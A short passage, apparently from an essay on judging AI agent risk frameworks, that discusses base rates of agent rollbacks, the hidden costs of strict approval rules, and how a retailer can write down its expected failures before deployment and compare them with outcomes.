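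A framework's warnings look more accurate when failures are common. If Sinch's figure is right and 74% of large enterprises have rolled back an agent, a framework that warned all of them would be correct about three times out of four, but it would be useless for deciding which agent to deploy.

Strict rules also look better in hindsight because the delays and extra work they cause get less attention. People rarely write about safe deletions that an engineer had to approve by hand, or customers who waited three days for a refund that an agent could have paid at once.

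The retailer can protect itself from this by writing down its expectations before the agent goes live. It could record the weaknesses it found, the failures it expects from them and how often, and the warnings it decided to accept. Six months later it could compare that record with the refunds it had to correct, including those that went wrong for reasons nobody had listed.
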